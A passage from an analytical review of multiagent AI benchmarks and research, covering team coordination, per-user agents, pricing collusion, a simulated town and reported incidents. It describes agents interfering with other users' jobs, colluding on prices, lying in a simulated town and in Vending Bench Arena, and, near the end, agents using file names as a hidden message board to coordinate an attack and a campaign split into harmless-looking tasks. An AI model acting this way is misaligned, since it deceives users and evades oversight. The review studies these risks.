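Most of these percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 35, so they probably come from a 35-task subset on which the ordinary team solved 54.3%. If so, the score with a written plan was lower by only about two tasks, which is too few to show that planning hurts. The gap between the single agent and the talking team is much larger.

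The two benchmarks probably produce different results because they give the single agent different tasks. In CooperBench, it does the same total work as the pair but has no partner to misunderstand. In AgentWorld, each agent takes one action per round, so a team of ten gets ten actions where a single agent presumably gets one. A team has an advantage when time is short and agents can divide the work, so the advantage depends on the task as much as on the model.

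AgentWorld also measures the share of a team's actions that contributed to its success. Another language model judges this by tracing causes backwards. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 32%, mostly because failed tasks count as 0. The team completed 52% of tasks, and on those the share was 61%. The average is therefore weak evidence for Shu and colleagues' conclusion that most actions were wasted.

Better performance on a task also doesn't always mean better coordination. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) found that teams combining different models made more progress on the basic task than teams of one model, but earned less of the reward for coordination.

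### One agent for each user

In these team tasks, all the agents want the same thing. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, asked what happens when each agent works for a different person. Their four domains are a shared computing budget, a queue of code changes before a release deadline, a fully booked clinic that has to fit in urgent patients, and a group order or booking. They compared a coordinator, one agent that receives everyone's requests, with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can exchange messages:

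| Domain and score | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, % of best possible value | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue, % of best possible value | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, % of urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders, coordinators produced a final order that honoured one user's special request, such as eating early because of medication, about twice as often as teams did. Depending on the domain, the study also included GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. These were recent models, though Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer ones by December 2026.

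No agent was told to maximise the group's total, so a low total doesn't prove that agents failed their users. But much of the loss helped nobody. In the computing domain, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also used part of the budget on jobs they never finished. Adding an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own raised scores at every team size.

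Agents can also reach a high total while behaving in ways that users would object to. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a ranking by total value alone would reward the interference.

Some of the failures came from the software around the models. In the group orders, somebody sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed runs. But in only 47–67% did that agent have the message in its context when it placed the order, because it could check out before new messages reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when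 the runs were repeated unchanged, so chance accounts for much of the recovery but not all.

Direct messaging didn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without it and 69.5% with it. The teams without it could still read shared patient notes.

### Groups of Claude agents

In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents running the company's own models had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate with agents that really shared code. All the games were bad, so none of these measures of coordination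 was a good guide to the quality of the result.

Another experiment tested whether groups can combine facts that different members hold. Four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the difficulty was in combining them.

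Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a pricing game, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and otherwise used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Q-learning sellers need many thousands of rounds of trial and error to reach high prices. These agents needed almost none, which makes sense if they had already learned from their training that price wars reduce profits.

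The most serious conflicts arose when three copies of a model had incompatible instructions for the same piece of software and didn't know about each other. Whichever model was used, the copies soon treated each other as deliberate opponents and obstructed each other's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out or never settled.

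Mythos models often won by force first and made peace afterwards, so greater ability didn't simply make agents more peaceful. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest that would decide whose version survived, and the losers accepted the result. One agent had looked for a criterion that seemed neutral but favoured its own version. Players in a game defined by a payoff table can't bargain over the rules like this.

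### What else could explain an agent's choices?

The web text used to train language models includes discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and what a sensible person should do. An agent that cooperates may be repeating advice from that text instead of responding to the payoffs. None of these studies measured how much of an agent's play comes from its training text. The VS-Bench scores suggest that familiarity with a game doesn't guarantee good play, but familiarity could still make an agent look more cooperative than it would be in an unfamiliar dilemma.

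One test would keep the prisoners' story but lower the temptation payoff from 5 to 2. Cooperating is then the best reply to a cooperator, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. An agent that plays both versions the same way is probably following the story. Lorè and Heydari (2023) used a related design in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, placing the same few games in different social settings. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting, while GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 responded to both the setting and the payoffs. All three models are now very old, and changing the setting measures the effect of wording rather than memory.

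In newer tests, the effect of the wording of agents' instructions ranges from negligible to larger than the gap between models. In the clinic test, three added instructions, including one to offer urgent patients only a same-day visit, raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator without them. In Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that warnings often failed to prevent collusion or unfairness when the rules made such behaviour profitable. Agents may respond better to instructions on how to achieve a goal they already have than to instructions to give up a gain.

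Agents may also behave differently if they realise they are in a test. *Coercion and Deception in AI to AI Management* describes a benchmark in which one model supervises another that refuses a task. Calling the two manager and subordinate, instead of peers, produced high levels of coercion in every model except Anthropic's, and it also made models more likely to recognise the test. The extra coercion could therefore partly reflect models playing a role they thought the test called for. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of recognising the test, researchers would need to keep the wording the same and compare runs in which the model recognised the test with runs in which it didn't. Even then, those runs might also differ in other ways.

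Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents in an early version of Anthropic's game-building test started at the same moment, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, although they could have chosen almost any name. Two of the 30 agents picked at random had at least a 35% chance of sharing a name. Copies should therefore find it easy to match each other, as in the Stag Hunt, and hard to do different things, as in a dispersion game or Clean Up. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk all adopted the same strategy and then all defected at once.

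This affects the statistics too. If the choices of $n$ agents all correlate with each other to degree $\rho$, their average is only as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. Running the same group several times gives better evidence than adding copies to it, and mixing models shows whether a result depends on everyone thinking alike.

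### Fifteen days in a simulated town

The longest of these tests ran for 15 days. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, placed ten agents in a town with over 40 locations, live news and New York's weather. The agents had to earn energy to stay alive. They could trade, keep diaries, pass laws by a 70% vote, and also steal, punch or set fire to buildings, all of which the rules prohibited. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, and the rest from Akkil and colleagues:

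| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Laws added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The town with no crimes had the most confirmed lies. Agents there told others that they had no credits left and needed help, when the town's records showed that they still had credits. They also voted for 98% of proposals, which might reflect consensus or only copies of one model agreeing with each other.

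The crime totals need adjusting for time. The Grok town lasted about four days, so it and the Gemini town both had around 46 crimes a day. Yet all the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died, so the crime rate alone can't explain the collapse. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crime but died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to survive.

The choice of model made more difference to crime than the time available. The towns had diverged within the first week, the Grok town ended before most of the 15 days had passed, and Claude agents had the full period and committed no crimes. These results fit poorly with the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* in September 2026, that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Assigned roles also seem to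 have mattered less than the model. An agent with the role of risk researcher broke rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok town.

Results from the mixed town bear on whether agents pick up their neighbours' habits. Emergence AI writes that peaceful Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft there. In Akkil and colleagues' count of punches, thefts and arson, the two Claude agents committed three offences in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. The Grok agents changed far more, with offences falling from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours could have caused the drop, but the evidence comes from three agents in one run. The crime totals are also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 and Emergence AI's chart shows 352.

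Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. However, seven of the ten agents had died by that point, leaving only three to commit crimes or be victims of them. The crime rate per surviving agent would help to separate the two explanations.

A long run reveals things that an hour's test would miss, such as whether agents run out of energy or whether a law they pass is still in use a week later. But the models' weights never changed, so the 15 days in the town were one long episode with a growing memory rather than 15 days of training. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found similar broad outcomes, though they report figures from only one run of each. To save money, they did not use each company's best models.

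Survival to day 15 also doesn't show that a town is stable. Agents could vote to create new members, but no town gained one, so the population could only shrink. If each Claude agent had a 2% chance of dying every day, independently of the others, all ten would still survive the 15 days about 5% of the time. A single run without deaths therefore can't rule out a daily risk slightly below 2%, and at 2% half the town would die in about five weeks.

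## How far can results be carried beyond the test domains?

Suppose method A reaches better joint outcomes than method B on a suite, and someone concludes that using A will lead to better outcomes over years. The conclusion depends on five premises:

- The domains resemble the situations that matter.
- A will meet a similar mix of agents.
- The rewards in the test capture what people value.
- The rules stay the same.
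- People continue to use A.

If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. If a premise failed, A could still turn out better, but the test would be weaker evidence of that.

### People in games and outside them

The most direct tests of resemblance come from experiments with people. Economists use small games to measure traits such as altruism and trust, and can then check whether the same person behaves similarly elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people to play seven games, which included dividing £10 with a stranger and paying into a shared fund. On another day, as each person left the laboratory, a research assistant asked them to help carry boxes, lend a phone or donate to a charity.

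Only one of the 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. Most of the players' decisions in different games correlated with each other, so they weren't choosing carelessly. However, only 44 to 73 people faced each situation outside the games. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would reach significance about one time in six, so the experiment could easily miss weak links.

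The same researchers later found that the correlation also averaged 0.14 across earlier studies, according to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). At that level, behaviour in a game accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour outside it. Some studies report more useful predictions. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* cites work in which medical students who were less altruistic in a game were more likely to choose high-income specialties and less likely to plan to work in underserved areas.

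Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a game predicts better when it is more like the outside situation. They began with a game in which a player divides €5 with another participant, then added features of a real charity collection. A few days after playing, participants met a charity collector on campus:

| Version of the game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Divide €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
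| Divide €5 with a charity | About 0.18 |
| Earn the €5 first, then divide it with a charity | About 0.58 |
| Earn the money, then meet a collector face to face | 0.65 |

Replacing the other participant with a charity made the game look more realistic but didn't improve its predictions. Most of the improvement came from having people earn the money. The last version is almost the same request as the one on campus, so its high correlation is not very surprising. None of the changes made the game better at predicting whether the same people would look up volunteering opportunities.

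Designers of multiagent domains also have difficulty knowing which details matter. A detailed map may not improve a test's predictions, but the number of steps between meetings can determine whether cooperation is an equilibrium.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list six objections that the economists Steven Levitt and John List raised to laboratory games in 2007. Players are rarely anonymous and know that experimenters are watching. The context, stakes and participants differ from those outside the laboratory, and the experimenter limits the players' choices and time. Some of these objections don't apply to a reinforcement learner trained from scratch, which has no reputation to protect, but a language model may detect that it is being tested. The limits on choices and time apply to both.

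*Preferences and constraints* (Pisor, Gervais and colleagues, 2020) argues, in reply to such critics, that games can reveal private preferences that interviews and observation cannot, and that researchers can design games that give insight into real-world behaviour. The donation experiment supports the point about design, but only for the situation the game was built to match.

### Partners from other developers

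Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that many results about whether learning converges unrealistically assume that all the agents learn in much the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme suffering that advanced AI could cause, describes a case in which this assumption changes how a method is judged.

LOLA learners from separate training runs, which represent agents from different companies, cooperated well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes, they often ended up with payoffs that both could have improved on.

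The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, so the learners only need a reason to choose it. Real negotiations usually have several, and the parties disagree about which is fair. A suite of only Prisoner's Dilemmas could therefore make a method look ready to negotiate with other companies' agents when it isn't.

In some ways, deployment could be closer to self-play than this suggests. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because the best models are expensive to train. Such agents would also share weaknesses and could fail at the same time.

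### People outside the game

A test suite usually counts only the rewards of the agents in it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) warn in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that agents can cooperate at the expense of others, as when bidders collude in an auction.

The pricing game that Carissimo and colleagues used makes it possible to calculate the harm. Customers benefit by the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. If demand falls smoothly as the price rises, this benefit is 12.5 when both sellers charge 1 and 4.5 when both charge 3:

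| Price | Sellers' total profit | Customers' benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The sellers who charge 3 would rank first by the learners' joint reward, but last if the ranking also counted the customers' outcomes.

The rewards may also misrepresent what an agent's own user wants. Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as research that takes the agents' preferences as given, and they treat matching those preferences to people's intentions as a problem for alignment research. A high joint score can't show that the agents' preferences match their users' intentions.

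### When the rules change

Most tests keep the payoffs fixed for the whole run. Outside the test domains, a temporary change in payoffs can have a permanent effect. The gradient learners from the Stag Hunt, for example, change their probability p of hunting stag by 0.1 × (4p − h) at each step. With h = 1, a pair that starts at p = 0.5 learns to hunt stag, which would count as a success in a test.

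Suppose that the payoff for hare rises to 5 for a while and then returns to 1. Both learners start to move towards hare. If the change lasts four steps, their probability of hunting stag is still 0.29, above the threshold of 0.25, and they recover. If it lasts five steps, that probability reaches 0 and they continue to hunt hare after the payoff returns to 1. This is the opposite of the outcome in the test, even though the final rules are the same.

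Dafoe and colleagues similarly worry that early deployed AI systems could lock later ones into a poor equilibrium, because cooperation depends heavily on established conventions and institutions.

People can also change the rules to prevent harm. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. A temporary halt in trading interrupted the fall. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for other groups of adaptive agents, or make agents return to earlier strategies if their behaviour passes a set limit. A test without such safeguards may make the long-term outcome look worse than it would be outside the test.

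### Will developers keep the better method?

Researchers who rank methods by joint reward take the point of view of a planner who cares about everyone. Developers have their own customers and competitors. Suppose that two companies each choose method A or method B for their agents. The first number in each cell of this invented table is the reward of the row company's agent:

| | Rival uses A | Rival uses B |
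|---|---|---|
| **Use A** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Use B** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A company that wants the highest reward for its own agent should use A, which earns 1 more than B whatever the rival uses. But when A plays against B, A earns 2 and B earns 3. If customers leave the company whose agent did worse, a company that switches to B gains customers from a rival that uses A. The rival then has a reason to switch too, and both agents earn 1 each instead of 4.

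This happens because an agent that uses A instead of B raises its partner's reward more than its own. With only two companies, that partner is always the competitor. The problem disappears in a larger market if customers compare average rewards and every company's agent meets every other equally often. With three companies, A and B then earn the same on average, and with four or more, A earns more, however many companies use each method. Replacement is therefore a greater danger when there are few developers, or when customers judge an agent by whether it beat its direct opponent.

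With other payoffs, a company could have a reason to drop A even if it wasn't losing customers. If B earned 5 against A, a company whose rival used A would get a higher reward by switching from A to B. The algorithm game in repeated matrix games represents this kind of choice, but it doesn't include customers who compare the two agents.

Hammond and colleagues describe such choices as selection pressures, because developers and users keep some systems and discard others. They report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents played a repeated social dilemma and passed successful strategies on to later generations. Cooperation among Claude agents stayed around 80–90%. Among GPT-4 agents it started near 70% and declined, and among Gemini agents it was often below 60%. These models are now old, but the differences suggest that whether a method persists depends on the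 agents under selection as well as the selection process.

Developers also have reasons to reject a method that wins. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena, where agents run competing businesses. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

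Anthropic could therefore undo an effect of competitive training after noticing it. The case doesn't show whether a developer would do the same if the change drove away many customers.

### Why run the tests now?

Clifton's 2020 research agenda concerns AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton accepts that such AI will probably differ greatly from current systems, but gives two reasons to experiment with today's systems anyway. Some aspects of current deep learning methods may persist, which would make today's results directly relevant. Even if they don't, the experiments can lay the groundwork for studying failures of cooperation in more advanced systems.

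The first reason still partly holds. Language-model agents are neural networks, and developers still use reinforcement learning to train them. But unlike the learners in a repeated matrix game, most of these agents don't update their weights while interacting with a particular partner. Results about how agents respond to incentives during training are therefore more likely to apply to them than results about how two learners adapt to each other over thousands of rounds.

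The second reason is that measures such as cross-play scores remain useful when the agents change, even to a different architecture, because researchers only need to pair agents and record their rewards.

Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to build domains in which cooperation is essential to success, difficult but learnable, and measurable. They also argue that the field has paid too much attention to games in which players have opposed interests. In their rough keyword analysis, such games received 10–15% of the multiagent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers.

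One objection is that researchers could leave the problem to later AI systems, which will be better at solving it. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that they probably will be, but replies that attempts to make early systems safe may fail, and then no one would have a trustworthy system to ask. Early systems would also have to bargain over the design of their successors, and competition might leave them little time to work out how to bargain well.

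Hammond and colleagues describe the basic difficulty of predicting from simulations as a trade-off between fidelity and tractability. A simulation has to be close enough to the real world to predict it, but simple enough to analyse. Large populations of the most advanced agents would cost too much to simulate, so Hammond and colleagues suggest training smaller models to imitate them within a restricted domain.

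Small errors in such imitations can add up. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 articles in different styles. At first, it could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about them. After eight rewrites, it could answer fewer than 60%, an average loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. A stand-in that lost only 2% per rewrite would look similar after one rewrite, with 94% correct instead of about 90%, but after eight it would still have 82% correct. Researchers therefore need to compare the stand-ins with the real agents in groups and over long chains of interaction, as well as one reply at a time.

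### Evidence from deployed systems

The pricing experiments are among the few that researchers can compare with a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that adopted the software raised their margins, but only if they had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it.

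One would expect that pattern if the software weakened competition, since a station without competitors has none to weaken. The pattern also agrees with the direction of the laboratory results. But Assad and colleagues had to infer from abrupt changes in pricing when stations adopted the software. Their evidence doesn't show whether the software learned to punish price cuts, as the sellers in some experiments appeared to, or raised prices in another way.

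Anderson's review provides evidence of a different kind. It describes three incidents that involved groups of AI agents:

- OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used file names as a hidden message board and shared methods of attack on it. Some reasoned that they should continue because others were doing so.
- Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between separate test runs.
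- A hacking group had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave these to other Claude agents.

Anderson concludes that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members, and that current evaluations do not measure what groups can do or tend to do. Apart from some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, Vending Bench Arena was the only multiagent evaluation in the documents that developers publish about their models.

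The Hugging Face incident also shows a limit of most test domains, which specify in advance how agents can communicate. In that incident, the agents set up their own message board. OpenAI cleared it without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. The agents were supposed to work independently, but their behaviour would have counted as a success in a test that rewarded cooperation.

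Three incidents are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. As Anderson notes, the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group changed their behaviour.

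### Claims that transfer best

A counterexample needs none of the five premises. If someone claims that self-interested learners always end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a single experiment in which they learn to cooperate disproves the claim, whether or not the game resembles anything else.

Q-learning sellers can reach high prices without instructions to collude, so a regulator can't assume that collusion requires an agreement. This result shows that such collusion is possible, but estimating how often it happens in real markets requires evidence such as the petrol study.

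The direction of an effect may also transfer. *An experimental look at trust, bargaining, and public goods in fishing communities* cites recent studies suggesting that the direction of differences in economic games generalises more readily than their size. A direction is more trustworthy if it holds across many conditions. Peysakhovich and Lerer's proof that prosocial agents increase the range of starting points that lead to joint hunting covers Stag Hunts with many payoffs. The effect of larger neural networks, by contrast, reversed between Gathering and Wolfpack.

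Clifton similarly asks whether any approaches to decision-making reliably lead to cooperation across many environments, or whether outcomes depend heavily on the details. Researchers can investigate this by varying the payoffs, partners and rules until an approach's effect on cooperation disappears or reverses. Knowing where that happens is often more useful than knowing the average effect, because people applying the result can check which side of that point their own situation is on.

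Claims about the size of an effect are the hardest to carry over. To claim that A will raise welfare by 10% over ten years, a researcher would need all five premises and an estimate of how quickly agents reach the outcome. Agents can take so long to move between equilibria that even a correct long-run prediction is irrelevant to those ten years.
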